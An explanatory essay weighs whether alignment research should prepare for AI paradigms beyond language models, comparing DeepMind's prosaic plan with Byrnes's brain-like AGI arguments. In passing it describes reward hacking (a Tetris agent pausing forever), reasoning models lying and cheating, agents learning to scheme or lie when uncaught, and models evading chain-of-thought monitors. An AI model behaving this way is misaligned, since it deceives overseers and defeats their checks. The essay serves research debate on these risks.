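# Should alignment research hedge against the return of neglected AI paradigms?

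## What the current AI paradigm is, and what hedging against its replacement would mean

Alignment research tries to make artificial intelligence (AI) systems act as their developers and users intend, even once the systems are more capable than the people supervising them. Most of it now studies one kind of system, the large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. AI researchers used quite different methods in earlier decades, and some expect the field to change methods again. The question is whether alignment researchers should spend part of their effort preparing for another change, and if so how much.

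A paradigm, in this context, is a shared basic way of building AI: what kind of system developers train, on what material, and by what learning method. The current paradigm consists of transformers that developers pretrain on human data and then tune with human feedback and reinforcement learning. (Google DeepMind's safety researchers draw the line more widely, around any system that combines learning and search.)

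### How developers make a language model

A language model is a neural network, a program made of many layers of simple connected units. The strength of each connection is an adjustable number called a weight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that a learning algorithm adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes. Nobody writes the rules the network uses to do its task. Usually, backpropagation works backwards through the layers to compute how a small change in each weight would affect the error, and gradient descent then moves every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error.

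Most leading models use a network design called the transformer. It takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its characteristic part is attention, which lets the network draw information at each token from the earlier tokens most relevant to it. This gives the network precise access to everything earlier in the text. But as Tan, Shen and colleagues (2026) note in *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models*, the number of comparisons between tokens grows with the square of the text's length, so a text twice as long needs about four times as many.

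Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training. Developers train the network to predict the next token in text from across the internet, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. The resulting base model contains a lot of information but is awkward to use because it only continues text. In an example from Lambert (2025), *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 completed the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with the right name, then went on to the governor of Florida, gambling law and facts about the calendar. Tülu 3, a model that had been through the later stages of training, gave only the name and the dates of the presidency.

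Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is one of those later stages. OpenAI set out the standard recipe in 2022 for its InstructGPT model. Developers first train the base model on roughly 10,000 examples of good answers, so that it learns to answer at all. Next, people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict which answer people would prefer. InstructGPT's developers used 33,000 prompts for this step. Finally, the language model answers a further batch of prompts (31,000 for InstructGPT), the reward model scores the answers, and the learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely.

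This last step maximises the average of r(x, y) − β·D, where r(x, y) is the reward model's score for answer y to prompt x, D measures how far the language model has drifted from its starting point, and β sets how heavily to penalise that drift. Developers include the penalty because the reward model only approximates human judgement, and a language model that optimises it too hard can produce answers that score well without being any better.

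The newest stage of training replaces the reward model, where possible, with a program that checks the answer. The program can compare the answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, or run a test on a piece of code. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) describes RLHF as teaching taste against a learned judge, and reinforcement learning with checkable answers as teaching judgement against a program. Models trained with checkable answers learn to write out long reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese model that made the method famous in early 2025, used only about 5% of its training computing power after pretraining. Lambert reports that reinforcement learning has taken a growing share at the leading developers since then.

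### Other ways to build AI

A reinforcement learning agent, or RL agent, learns mainly by acting and receiving reward, with no human text to imitate. Lambert introduces the idea with a thermostat that can switch a heater on or off and earns one point whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F. It begins by switching at random and, over many trials, settles on a sensible rule. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned this way by playing against itself, and reached superhuman strength at chess and Go. RLHF uses the same mathematics, but it starts from a pretrained model and usually treats one prompt and one answer as the whole episode, whereas an RL agent's episode may last thousands of steps.

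Evolutionary methods make varied copies of a candidate solution, score them, keep the ones that score well and repeat. They need only a score for each copy, so they can train systems where backpropagation doesn't work, such as programs whose behaviour changes abruptly.

Symbolic methods use explicit rules, logic or programs that a person can read, rather than learned numerical weights. A proof checker that accepts a theorem only when every step follows from the axioms is a symbolic system. So is a chess program that evaluates positions using rules its author wrote.

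World models are harder to define. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li calls the phrase one of the "most overloaded terms in AI today" in ABC News' *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026). The shared idea is a learned simulator that predicts how a system's surroundings will change, especially in response to the system's own actions, so that the system can test a plan before carrying it out. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, imagine a health assistant that predicts how recommending a local gym would affect a user's heart rate and sleep.

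Finally, "brain-like artificial general intelligence (AGI)" is the term Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher at the Astera Institute, uses for a future AI that learns continually by methods like those of the human brain. In *The Man Who Might SOLVE AI Alignment*, the interviewer, Shapira, describes it as actor-critic reinforcement learning, in which one part of the system chooses actions and another estimates how much reward will follow. Byrnes grants that neuroscientists dispute whether the brain uses reinforcement learning, and suspects that much of the dispute is about how broadly to define the term.

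### Three degrees of change

The more a new paradigm differs from today's models, the more existing safety research it could make obsolete.

The mildest change is a new component inside the network. An attention layer keeps a separate record of every earlier token. A recurrent layer compresses earlier tokens into a memory of fixed size, which takes less computation but, as *Do Language Models Need Sleep?* (2026) points out, loses detail. Developers have already replaced some attention layers with recurrent ones. Two large Chinese models of 2026, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-2.4T, use three recurrent layers for every attention layer. Tan and colleagues classify 17 of 27 model releases from the first nine months of 2026 as hybrids, compared with none of six from 2022 and 2023. They chose the sample by hand, and their hybrids include models that mix different kinds of attention, so the figures overstate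 the move to recurrence. All eleven leading open-weight models they compared (models whose weights anyone can download) still have some attention. Whether to call a network with both kinds of layer a transformer is partly a matter of taste, since developers can pretrain and tune it much as before.

A larger change would be for AI systems to learn mainly from their own experience instead of human text. Silver and Sutton argue that human data is close to exhausted as a source of progress in mathematics, coding and science, and that agents should learn mostly from data they generate by interacting with an environment. Their leading example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system for proving theorems. It started from about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians, generated a hundred million more by trial and error against a proof checker, and reached medal standard at the International Mathematical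 Olympiad. Language models that practise on checkable problems already learn partly this way, so the change is one of degree. Such practice took up 5% of the computing time used to train DeepSeek-R1, so human text was clearly still the main source of its learning, although computing time is only a rough measure of where a model's abilities come from.

The deepest change is a new learning algorithm. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) trains a small language model from scratch without backpropagation. The method makes many copies of the network, adds different random noise to the weights of each, and scores every copy on how well it predicts text. It then shifts the original weights towards the noise from the copies that scored well. If Eᵢ is the noise in copy i and fᵢ is that copy's score, the shift is proportional to the average of Eᵢ × fᵢ over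 all the copies. Separate noise for every weight in every copy would overload the hardware, so the method builds each copy's noise from two thin matrices, which makes training about a hundred times faster for models with a billion weights. This made it possible to use up to 1,048,576 copies, compared with at most 1,440 in a well-known 2017 experiment.

Their recurrent model reached 3.40 bits per byte, a measure of prediction error where lower is better, against 3.58 for a transformer trained with backpropagation. The comparison probably favors the evolutionary method, because the transformer was trained with plain stochastic gradient descent, which laboratories don't normally use for large transformers. Still, the recurrent model is a working language model trained without backpropagation, the algorithm nearly all others depend on. Other researchers have applied the evolutionary method to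 existing models. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) uses it to train a model to judge whether it knows an answer, a task that requires comparing two separate outputs, so ordinary backpropagation doesn't work for it.

The three changes don't have to happen together. Sarkar and colleagues changed the component and the algorithm but kept human text as the source of learning, whereas AlphaProof changed the source. Sarkar and colleagues also prove that, with small enough noise, the evolutionary update approaches the gradient that backpropagation would have computed. Replacing the algorithm may therefore be a smaller change than it sounds, at least for this family of methods. Brain-like AGI would probably differ from today's models in both source and algorithm.

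### What alignment researchers work on

There is no agreed list of the kinds of alignment research. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts risk assessment in one chapter and the specification, design and verification of trustworthy systems in another. *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt (2025)*, by a postdoctoral researcher, starts with the teaching of values. The main kinds of work that come up in later sections are these:

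- Value specification: giving a system the right objective, for instance through RLHF.
- Scalable oversight: supervising work that people cannot easily check for themselves, for instance by having two AI systems debate it.
- Interpretability: reading what a model is computing from its internal activity.
- Evaluation: testing what a model can do and how it tends to behave.
- Chain-of-thought monitoring: reading a model's written reasoning for signs of bad intent.
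- Control: limiting the damage that an untrusted model could do, with monitors and restricted permissions.
- Theory: working out mathematically how goals and decisions behave in any capable agent, whatever its construction.

Much of this is prosaic alignment, meaning research that assumes advanced AI will come from roughly today's methods. Some of the work depends on that assumption much more than the rest. For example, monitoring a chain of thought requires a model that reasons in readable text, whereas a behavioural test can be run on any system whose behaviour can be observed.

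### Neglected by whom

People who call an approach "neglected" can mean three different things, and an approach can be neglected in one sense and crowded in another.

Leading laboratories may neglect learning from experience. Silver and Sutton write that the field "largely discarded" it when language models proved more general. That is less true now that laboratories train language models on tasks whose answers can be checked, but it still holds for agents that learn from scratch.

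Investors may neglect a rival approach. Language models receive far more money than anything else. ABC News refers to trillions of dollars committed to developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI. Yet a rival approach can be small by that standard and still be well funded. Silver's new company reportedly sought about a billion dollars in its first round, according to the blog post *Learning from experience* (2026).

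Safety researchers may also neglect an approach, and this sense of neglect matters most for hedging. Byrnes argues in *We need a field of Reward Function Design* that hardly anyone studies what a reinforcement learning agent's reward should be, although the reward determines what the agent becomes good at. If AlphaZero were rewarded for losing and penalised for winning, the same program would become superb at losing. Byrnes estimates that a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning devotes a few paragraphs to choosing the reward and the rest to maximising it. An approach is worrying when it has money and talent behind it but almost nobody working on its safety. An approach that everyone ignores is less urgent, though it could also catch everyone unprepared.

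### A choice about dividing effort

A hedge is effort spent preparing for a case one thinks less likely, to limit the loss if it happens. Someone can therefore expect language models to lead all the way to the most capable AI and still favour a hedge, just as a homeowner who expects no fire buys insurance. But alignment researchers, money and time are limited, and a good researcher who spends a year on the reward functions of hypothetical agents cannot spend it on models that hundreds of millions of people already use. The practical question is how to divide these resources, and devoting them all to language models is one possible answer.

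Researchers who disagree about hedging differ on four points. The first is how likely a successor paradigm is to replace the current one as the route to the most capable AI, and whether that would happen within years or decades. The second is transfer, the share of today's safety work that would remain useful under the successor. If most of it would, work on language models is already a hedge. The third is warning time, the interval between the first clear sign that a successor works and the point at which it is dangerous. If that interval is long, or if AI systems can do much of the research themselves by then, waiting would do little harm. The fourth is how much additional researchers would achieve, so people who agree on the first three points can still divide the effort differently. The first few researchers in an empty field may achieve more than the same number added to a crowded one,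 or they may spend a decade on a kind of AI that nobody ever builds.

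## The case for concentrating on the current paradigm

Researchers can favour concentrating on language models without believing that these models are the last stage of AI. The argument predates the transformer, and its first version required only a modest probability that AI would keep using the methods of the time.

### Christiano's argument for prosaic alignment

Paul Christiano, who later led alignment work on language models at OpenAI, argued in November 2016 that "prosaic AGI" should probably be the largest focus of alignment research. He used the term to mean a system that can replicate human behaviour and is built without any qualitatively new idea about how intelligence works. Developers might build one by giving known learning methods much more data and computing power. Christiano put the chance of this above 10%. He also thought that nobody knew how to align such a system, and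 that building one would not by itself teach anyone how.

Part of Christiano's reasoning was that the work could start at once. Most proposals for aligning a learning system depend only weakly on details such as the network's design, so researchers lose little by not knowing them. Christiano also put a bound on this loss. If researchers work on the most likely version of an unknown detail, and that version has probability p, then knowing the detail in advance would make their work at most 1/p times as valuable. If they have a 25% chance of having picked the right design, that is a factor of four. But this is an average, and researchers who pick the wrong design may find that their work is worth very little. A whole field therefore has more reason than one person to work on several designs.

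Christiano also guessed that an hour of alignment work is worth about ten times as much if powerful AI arrives within 15 years as it is if AI arrives later, because an early arrival leaves other people less time to work on the problem. The sooner powerful AI arrives, the more likely developers are to have built it with existing methods.

Some researchers, especially at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought that aligning prosaic AGI was probably infeasible. Christiano replied that impossibility claims are very hard to establish, because they cover every possible method. He added that if the sceptics were right, strong evidence for their view would be worth having, because it would show that developers had to coordinate to avoid a catastrophe.

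In 2016 Christiano thought reinforcement learning was the most likely way to train such a system. People now use "prosaic" for work on language models, and that work looks less far ahead. Rohin Shah, who heads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, told the podcast host Robert Wiblin in December 2025 that prosaic researchers look at what is going wrong now, forecast what will go wrong with the next few models over perhaps a year, and address it with fairly normal machine learning research.

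### DeepMind's assumption that the paradigm will continue

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) give a detailed defence of planning around the current paradigm. They find it plausible that developers will build powerful AI by 2030, so they want an "anytime" approach, one that a developer could put in place quickly whenever it became necessary. That favours methods that fit the way developers already train and run models. They also argue that nobody can plan safety measures without some picture of how developers will build AI, and they expect the current paradigm to remain the dominant route to more capable AI for the foreseeable future.

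They define the paradigm by three ideas: scaling up computation and data, using learning and search to turn those resources into abilities, and finding algorithmic innovations that make learning and search more efficient. The assumption could prove wrong if progress stalls before AI becomes dangerous, or if a new paradigm displaces the current one. They make three claims against each possibility.

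Proponents of concentrating on the current paradigm argue that progress is unlikely to stall soon. They claim that growth in computation, data and algorithmic efficiency drove past progress, can plausibly continue for another five years, and will keep producing more capable AI. The historical claim has strong support. The computation used in the largest training runs grew about fourfold a year between 2010 and 2024, and the computation needed to reach a given level of performance on language halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023.

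Shah and colleagues base their forecast for the next five years on a 2024 analysis by Sevilla and colleagues, who looked for obstacles in the supply of electricity, chips and data, and in the minimum time that each training step takes. None of these ruled out a training run in 2030 with 10,000 times the computation of GPT-4. Such a run would cost hundreds of billions of dollars, but labour income is more than half of world output, so the reward for automating work is enormous. The claim that more inputs will keep producing more ability has the least support. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they mostly extrapolate from the track record.

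Shah and colleagues argue that the current paradigm is unlikely to be displaced because it has a large head start in money and expertise, continued progress will reduce the incentive to invest in anything else, and no mature alternative looks nearly as promising. The cost of training leading models rose 2.4-fold a year from 2016 to 2024, and companies that switched would risk losing the value of what they had built. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that rising training costs also increase the reward for finding a cheaper method, but they still expect the current paradigm to attract the vast majority of research investment. They also concede that their argument from the lack of alternatives is "not decisive", because the history of science contains many paradigm shifts.

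The head start protects the current paradigm only against rivals that need similar resources. Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, guesses that brain-like AI could be trained to human level on about one consumer graphics chip. If so, having giant data centres would give the current paradigm very little protection. His figure comes from contested estimates of how much computation the brain does, so it is weak evidence that a rival that needs so little computing power is coming. But DeepMind's argument from investment gives no reason to think that such a rival isn't coming.

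Shah and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption could be wrong. If progress stalls, their plan becomes less relevant, but so does the danger. If a new paradigm takes over, many of their plans "will no longer be appropriate" and they would need to fundamentally rethink their approach. They also recommend investing in slower research that could provide more safety, such as formal methods and agent foundations (the mathematical study of goal-directed systems), although not as a leading developer's main approach. Their case for prioritising the current paradigm therefore leaves room for a hedge. In *On Google's Safety Plan*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz found their defence of the assumption "strong and convincing" but thought they should be more uncertain.

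### What counts as a new paradigm

Part of the disagreement about paradigm shifts is over how to define the current paradigm. Shah and colleagues include both large language models and deep reinforcement learning combined with search, as in DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo. AlphaGo learned partly from human games, but successors such as AlphaZero needed none. On this definition, the agents that Silver and Sutton present as the start of a new era would continue the current paradigm.

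Critics define the current paradigm differently. Byrnes uses "LLM" to include models that handle images, use tools or have been through later stages of training, but the term clearly excludes a self-taught Go program. Byrnes expects a paradigm shift and DeepMind's safety researchers do not, yet because their definitions differ, both could say they had been right if a brain-like reinforcement learning agent arrived.

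A second DeepMind report, *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), defines the current paradigm much more narrowly, as models pretrained on human data and fixed once tuning ends. It reports a "relatively broad consensus" that such models are insufficient for human-level AGI. Samuel Albanie, Allan Dafoe and Shane Legg co-wrote this report and also signed the 2025 plan. They have not necessarily changed their minds, because the report counts many of the missing pieces, including the ability to keep learning after training, as "evolutions" of the current paradigm. It reserves "paradigm shift" for more dramatic changes, with pretraining by reinforcement learning as one possible example.

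Developers are already moving towards that boundary. Genewein and colleagues report that the later stages of training, which often consist of artificial reinforcement learning tasks, have started to match and exceed pretraining in the amount of computation they use. They also cite an estimate that high-quality text will run out later this decade. Data that AI systems generate by acting in simulations and in the real world might make up for the shortage. Developers could therefore continue the paradigm, as DeepMind broadly defines it, by adopting methods that fall outside the narrow definition.

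The broad definition makes DeepMind's assumption more likely to hold, but less informative about whether the safety plan would work. Shah and colleagues restrict the plan to abilities that foundation models (the large pretrained models behind today's chatbots) acquire through gradient descent. A general-purpose agent that learned everything by trial and error could satisfy the assumption and still fall outside the plan.

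Some of the plan would probably still apply to such an agent. Any system that learns and searches needs an accurate signal of whether its actions are good or bad, and much of DeepMind's research is about providing one. Chain-of-thought monitoring is less likely to apply. Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, attribute the readability of a language model's reasoning to its pretraining on human language. An agent that had never learned from text would have no reason to think in English.

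### The argument from probability

People often conflate two reasons for concentrating on language models. The first is that language models will probably lead to dangerous AI, and the second is that this case is nearer and easier to work on, so it deserves the effort whatever its exact probability. Byrnes drew this distinction in a forum comment in June 2024 and called both positions reasonable. But he complained that many researchers who would give the second reason if pressed have lost track of it and talk as though the first were settled. For instance, they predict which companies will build the first AGI based on which are best at training language models today.

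Byrnes (2023), in *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*, describes researchers who say, when asked, that there is a 50% chance or more of AI arriving by a route other than language models, but who then speak and act as if there were no such chance. By 2025 he estimated that probably over 95% of people in alignment, safety and governance see language models as on a smooth path to superintelligence. He once opened a specialist forum at random and scrolled past 20 posts before he found one that did not concern today's language models or assume that they would scale to superintelligence. These are one critic's impressions, and he has not done a survey.

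The argument from probability requires language models not only to keep improving but also to acquire the abilities that would make them dangerous, and to do so before some other kind of AI does. In a June 2026 update to his 2023 essay, Byrnes compares them with chess engines. Each new version of Stockfish easily beats the last, with no plateau in sight, but chess engines are not going to take over the world. Language models might likewise keep improving at some things and remain bad at others that matter more. His example from 2025 of such an ability was founding a company and growing it to a billion dollars a year in revenue with no human help.

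This objection applies to the weakest step in DeepMind's case, that more computation will bring more of the abilities that matter. But the comparison with chess understates how broad AI progress has been, since Stockfish has only become better at chess. Genewein and colleagues list AI runs that constructed a proof of blowup for the forced Navier–Stokes equations, moved a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks, and found and drafted patches for nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel. A sceptic now has to explain which important ability language models will continue to lack, and why.

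The argument would fail if systems built on the current paradigm kept falling short at long, open-ended projects while improving at everything else, or if a rival method caught up at far lower cost. It is also weaker for the years after 2030, where DeepMind's evidence about inputs ends. Shah and colleagues expect the paradigm to last longer than that but offer much less support for the later years.

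### The argument from tractability

Someone who doubts that language models will lead to dangerous AI can still accept the argument from tractability. Let p be the probability that they will, and assume for simplicity that a successor will if they don't. Let k be the value of an hour's work on language models if they lead to dangerous AI, divided by the value of an hour's work on the successor if it does. An hour on language models is the better bet when p × k > 1 − p, or equivalently when p > 1/(1 + k). That threshold is about 9% if k is 10 and about 33% if k is 2.

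Christiano's factor of ten is not quite this k, because he was comparing early AI with late AI, and a successor could also come early. But there are other reasons to think that k is well above one. Researchers who study language models can test their ideas on real systems and drop the ones that fail, which nobody can do for a kind of AI that doesn't exist yet. Shah and Farquhar report that DeepMind's interpretability researchers had focused on sparse autoencoders, which split a network's internal activity into simpler parts. After getting mostly negative results on a variety of practical tasks, they moved most of their effort elsewhere. DeepMind's researchers also tested the common view that a chain of thought is too unreliable to be worth monitoring. They found that models struggle to evade a monitor when a task is so hard that they have to write out their reasoning to solve it.

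Putting a safety method into a product is also slow. Shah told Wiblin that DeepMind's Gemini model has to satisfy perhaps a hundred constraints at once, and that a change meant to improve safety can unexpectedly interfere with other constraints. His team now needs people who can implement the obvious measure more than people who can devise the ideal one. This favours starting early on the systems that companies sell. It also means that a successor with a different training process would require much of this engineering again.

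The ratio k shrinks as language-model research gets more crowded, and if Byrnes's 95% is roughly right, the field is already crowded. k is also large only if studying today's models helps align dangerous ones, which *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment* disputes. The systems people fear are agents that model the world as well as humans do and pursue alien goals, and it is far from obvious that current training methods produce such agents. If they don't, researchers can easily run experiments on current models but will learn little about the real danger from them.

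Shah and Farquhar took the opposite view in July 2026, when they restated DeepMind's position and said the 2025 plan was still the best account of their team's vision. They think the systems that will substantially speed up AI research will probably be similar enough to current models that progress on aligning current models has a good chance of carrying over. They also want to be ready in case AI advances quickly and near-future Gemini models drive AI research themselves. This second reason applies the argument from tractability to the next few models, and it does not depend on a fast advance being likely.

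The team has shifted its own work accordingly. It used to avoid alignment problems that were current priorities for Gemini, because they took a lot of effort and seemed to be poor analogies for future risks. It now has a group that works closely with the Gemini developers on these problems.

Byrnes accepts some of this reasoning. In *Foom & Doom 1* he says he doesn't want to discourage anyone from planning for language models that reach superintelligence, although he believes they never will. DeepMind's researchers are preparing first for a less capable language model, one good enough to speed up AI research. If such a model could also do alignment research, it might help to align whatever replaced it, and today's work would be useful even if the paradigm changed later. The model would have to arrive long enough before the new paradigm to do that research.

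## The case for preparing now for a different kind of AI

Byrnes doubts that language models will do the alignment research that a successor requires. He expects them to go on helping researchers much as search engines and programming tools do. But he thinks people can start this research before the successor exists, because he expects it to work like the human brain, which they can already study. He made this case in two posts in June 2025, arguing in *Foom & Doom 1* that such an AI is possible and in *Foom & Doom 2* that it would be harder to align than a language model. He hopes that the people trying to build it will keep failing, at least until there is a much better plan for making it safe.

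He wants the work to start early because he guesses that such an AI could go from seemingly irrelevant to superintelligent in two years or less. Ryan Greenblatt of the safety organisation Redwood Research expects a slower advance.

### The human brain as an existence proof

Byrnes cites the human cortex, the outer layer of the brain, as evidence that a better learning algorithm exists. *Foom & Doom 1* describes it as a roughly uniform learning machine, with about 100 million repeating units of around six layers each, which starts out more or less random and learns from experience. The instructions for building the brain have to fit into a fairly small genome, and little evolution separates humans from chimpanzees. Yet humans used this one design to invent farming, science and rockets, which have no obvious connection to life on the African savannah. Byrnes concludes that intelligence has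 a "simple(ish) core" that nobody has worked out yet. Neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories about what the layers do.

One of Byrnes's examples is Nicaraguan Sign Language, which children created without having grown up with a grammatical language. A language model trained on no grammatical text would not start producing grammar. Another example, from *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, is that a person can learn to drive with minimal instruction and about a week of practice, while developing self-driving cars took dozens of experts, 15 years and $5 billion. Commenters replied that this comparison overstates the brain's advantage, because a learner driver already has eyes and reflexes shaped by evolution and years of experience of the world, and engineers have spent more than a century redesigning cars and roads to suit human drivers.

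The brain shows that some algorithm can do what people do, but language models might still get there by another route, and might do so before researchers discover the brain's method. Byrnes believes that language models will never get there, but he says outright that he won't argue for this in the posts. The posts therefore give a reader who disagrees with him a reason to expect a second route to powerful AI, but no reason to expect language models to fail.

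### Why nobody has found it yet

One objection is that companies have spent billions of dollars on AI, so someone would have found a much better method if one existed. Byrnes concedes that very profitable technologies rarely advance in sudden leaps that could have happened years earlier, but he offers a few exceptions, such as Bitcoin and wheels on suitcases. He also points to ideas that were hard to find but simple in hindsight, such as Judea Pearl's framework for reasoning about cause and effect, which cleared up decades of confusion.

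His other example was the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical conjecture that nobody had proved when he wrote, despite a million-dollar prize. This supports his point that a big reward doesn't guarantee a quick discovery.

Others object that a new paradigm would be just another flavour of machine learning. Byrnes agrees that brain-like AGI would be machine learning, but thinks its differences from current systems would still matter. Even among existing designs, transformers and older recurrent networks improve at different rates as developers add computing power, so the trends for language models may be a poor guide to a quite different algorithm. He thinks the difference would matter even more for alignment. *Foom & Doom 2* discusses MuZero, a DeepMind game-playing system that learned by reinforcement and planned with a model of the game. Byrnes considers brain-like AGI closer to MuZero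 than to any chatbot.

### Imitation and reward

Random outputs are almost never steps in a skilful plan, so when an AI's output is one, there must be an explanation. Byrnes argues in *Foom & Doom 2* that the explanation for a language model is 99% that a person would have written something similar in a similar situation, whereas a brain-like AGI would produce the output because the rewards it has received made it want to carry out the plan.

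Pretraining turns what a model observes directly into what it does. If the next letter in the training text is "a", the model becomes more likely to output "a" in that context. A person who hears a speech, by contrast, learns to predict the sounds but doesn't automatically start making them. People do copy each other, but only when they want to. For example, they are more likely to take up skateboarding if someone they admire does it, and less likely if someone they despise does.

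Byrnes illustrates the 99% with invented numbers. Before training, a model might have a 10⁻⁵⁰ chance of writing a correct proof of a difficult theorem. Pretraining might raise that to 0.1%, RLHF to 1%, and reinforcement learning with checkable answers to 30%. If each doubling of the probability counts as one bit, pretraining supplies about 156 of the 164 bits, or 95%. That is a little under his 99%, but the bigger problem is that bits may be the wrong measure, because it could take very few of them to change what a capable model is trying to do.

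If Byrnes is right about imitation, his account explains why today's models mostly seem nice. People who behave kindly in written text are usually not planning to betray anyone, and the model learns that pattern. RLHF then removes rude and incoherent behaviour. Raters can't distinguish sincere kindness from kindness that lasts only until betrayal is advantageous, but the sincere kind was already more common before RLHF. Reinforcement learning with checkable answers is riskier because it rewards any method of success that the checker accepts. Byrnes suspects that this is why users have caught newer reasoning models lying and cheating more often.

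A brain-like AGI would start without this inheritance. It would observe people the way it observes waterfalls, as facts about the world. If it saw a man queue for ice cream, it would learn that queuing leads to ice cream, but it would queue only if it already wanted some. It could likewise learn exactly what people feel without caring. Byrnes compares this outlook to a callous sociopath's and thinks it's the default for any mind without social drives.

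A brain-like AGI's desires would come from its reward function, the code that scores outcomes as good or bad. Reinforcement learning programs have exploited loopholes in these functions before. One paused a game of Tetris indefinitely to avoid losing. RLHF has loopholes too, but it limits the damage by penalizing a model for drifting from its original behaviour, and a model that drifts too far tends to produce gibberish and become less capable. A brain-like AGI couldn't have this safeguard, because reinforcement learning would have to build all of its behaviour, and a penalty on drift would stop it from becoming competent. Without the penalty, a badly chosen reward would produce a capable agent with strange goals.

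This argument assumes that the successor to language models won't learn by imitating humans. In a comment on *Foom & Doom 1*, Greenblatt replied that nearly all paradigms let developers mix imitation with reinforcement learning, and that a brain-like system would probably perform better if it also imitated a vast amount of good human data. Greenblatt was arguing about the speed of progress, but the point also applies to alignment. A hybrid might learn some human decency along with human knowledge, and developers would have a commercial reason to build one. It is an open question, for language models too, how much of that decency would survive heavy reinforcement learning.

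### A learning part and a steering part

In Byrnes's view, human brains are also driven by reward, yet most people are not sociopaths. He researches why, and whether programmers could build something similar into AI.

An essay in Asterisk explains the theory of the brain he works from, which divides the brain into two systems. The learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, begins with little useful knowledge and builds a model of the world. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is mostly fixed by the genes. It produces reflexes and sends the signals that train the learning subsystem. It rewards food and warmth, as well as play and exploration, whose benefits come only later. On this theory, squirrels learn to bury nuts and people learn to deceive each other because their steering subsystems reward different things, even though their learning subsystems are built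 in much the same way.

The theory has to explain how fixed circuits can respond to concepts that are learned during life. A scientist who makes a mistake in front of an admired colleague feels ashamed, but evolution can't have wired the concept "admired colleague" into the brainstem. Byrnes proposes a set of circuits, perhaps hundreds or thousands, that he calls Thought Assessors. Each one receives input from many neurons in the learning subsystem and learns to predict one signal from the steering subsystem, such as a flinch or the onset of tears. It keeps the inputs that improve its predictions and drops the rest. In time it responds to the learned concept, and the steering subsystem can use its output without representing the concept itself.

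Laughter is one of his most developed examples. Hypothalamic circuits may trigger it when an animal detects slight danger but is otherwise safe, as in tickling. A Thought Assessor that learns to predict laughter would gradually attach it to more abstract mixtures of threat and safety, such as jokes.

Some of the evidence fits Byrnes's theory. A 2023 study of the mouse brain found a disproportionate number of its distinct cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, as one would expect if evolution had put its detailed instructions there. When a young songbird practises, its dopamine neurons respond to how closely each note matches a remembered song from its tutor, so its brain can compute a reward from something it has learned. But these findings support the broad division of labour much more than they support the particular circuits Byrnes proposes. Asterisk's essay calls the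 theory "far from validated in its details" and suggests that testing it properly would take huge brain-mapping projects and more than a few years.

### Designing a reward function

If the theory is roughly right, the most important choice in building a brain-like AGI would be what to put in its reward function. As Byrnes points out in *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, a penalty for lying, for example, can apply only when someone or something detects the lie, so in practice it is a penalty for getting caught. An agent that sometimes lies without being caught will learn that it can benefit from doing so.

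In a companion post, *Reward Function Design* (2025), Byrnes calls a reward "behaviorist" if it depends only on visible actions and the state of the world. He argues that nearly all the rewards in the research literature are behaviorist and would eventually teach a powerful agent to scheme. Human social rewards seem different to him because they depend partly on what a person is thinking. For example, someone can feel proud an hour after a conversation, when they realise that a confusing remark was a compliment.

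Byrnes explains this with a simpler case, in which a person sees a large spider and then shuts their eyes. The spider is still there, but the visual circuit that detects spiders stops responding. If the brain's reward depended only on that circuit, the person would learn that shutting their eyes solves the problem. A Thought Assessor that has learned to predict the spider signal can keep the reward negative for as long as the person believes the spider is nearby. Byrnes thinks a similar mechanism makes people care about absent friends. An AI version would need a reward function that could take some of the system's own thoughts as input, which is a basic form of interpretability.

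By July 2026 Byrnes was working out which human drives to copy. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), he concentrates on two. Sympathy Reward makes it pleasant to think a friend is happy and unpleasant to think the friend is suffering. Approval Reward makes people enjoy the thought that someone they like or admire approves of them, and he believes it gives rise to pride, honesty and respect for norms. He would leave out the drives that make people enjoy an enemy's suffering or want to pick fights.

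Byrnes thinks the AI would need both Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward. A superintelligence with only Sympathy Reward might strap everyone to tables and put them on heroin drips. Approval Reward should counter this by making the AI want to be an agent that respects people's choices. He tentatively favours an AI that takes pride in finding the truth and telling people, even when they disagree, but he doesn't yet know how to write the code.

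### Silver and Sutton's proposal

Silver and Sutton are among the few advocates of reinforcement learning agents who have published a plan for making them safe. In "The Era of Experience" they propose that a neural network should calculate an agent's reward from measurements of the world, chosen to suit the user's request. For a user who wants to get fitter, it might combine heart rate, sleep and steps taken. The agent would optimise this reward from moment to moment. The user would also report how satisfied they were, and the system would use these reports to adjust which measurements the reward was based on.

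They argue that this makes mistakes recoverable. If an agent told to make paperclips began to alarm people, the system could detect their concern and change the reward before the agent used up the Earth's resources. They also expect the slow pace of real-world experiments to limit the speed of progress. They acknowledge that none of this guarantees perfect alignment.

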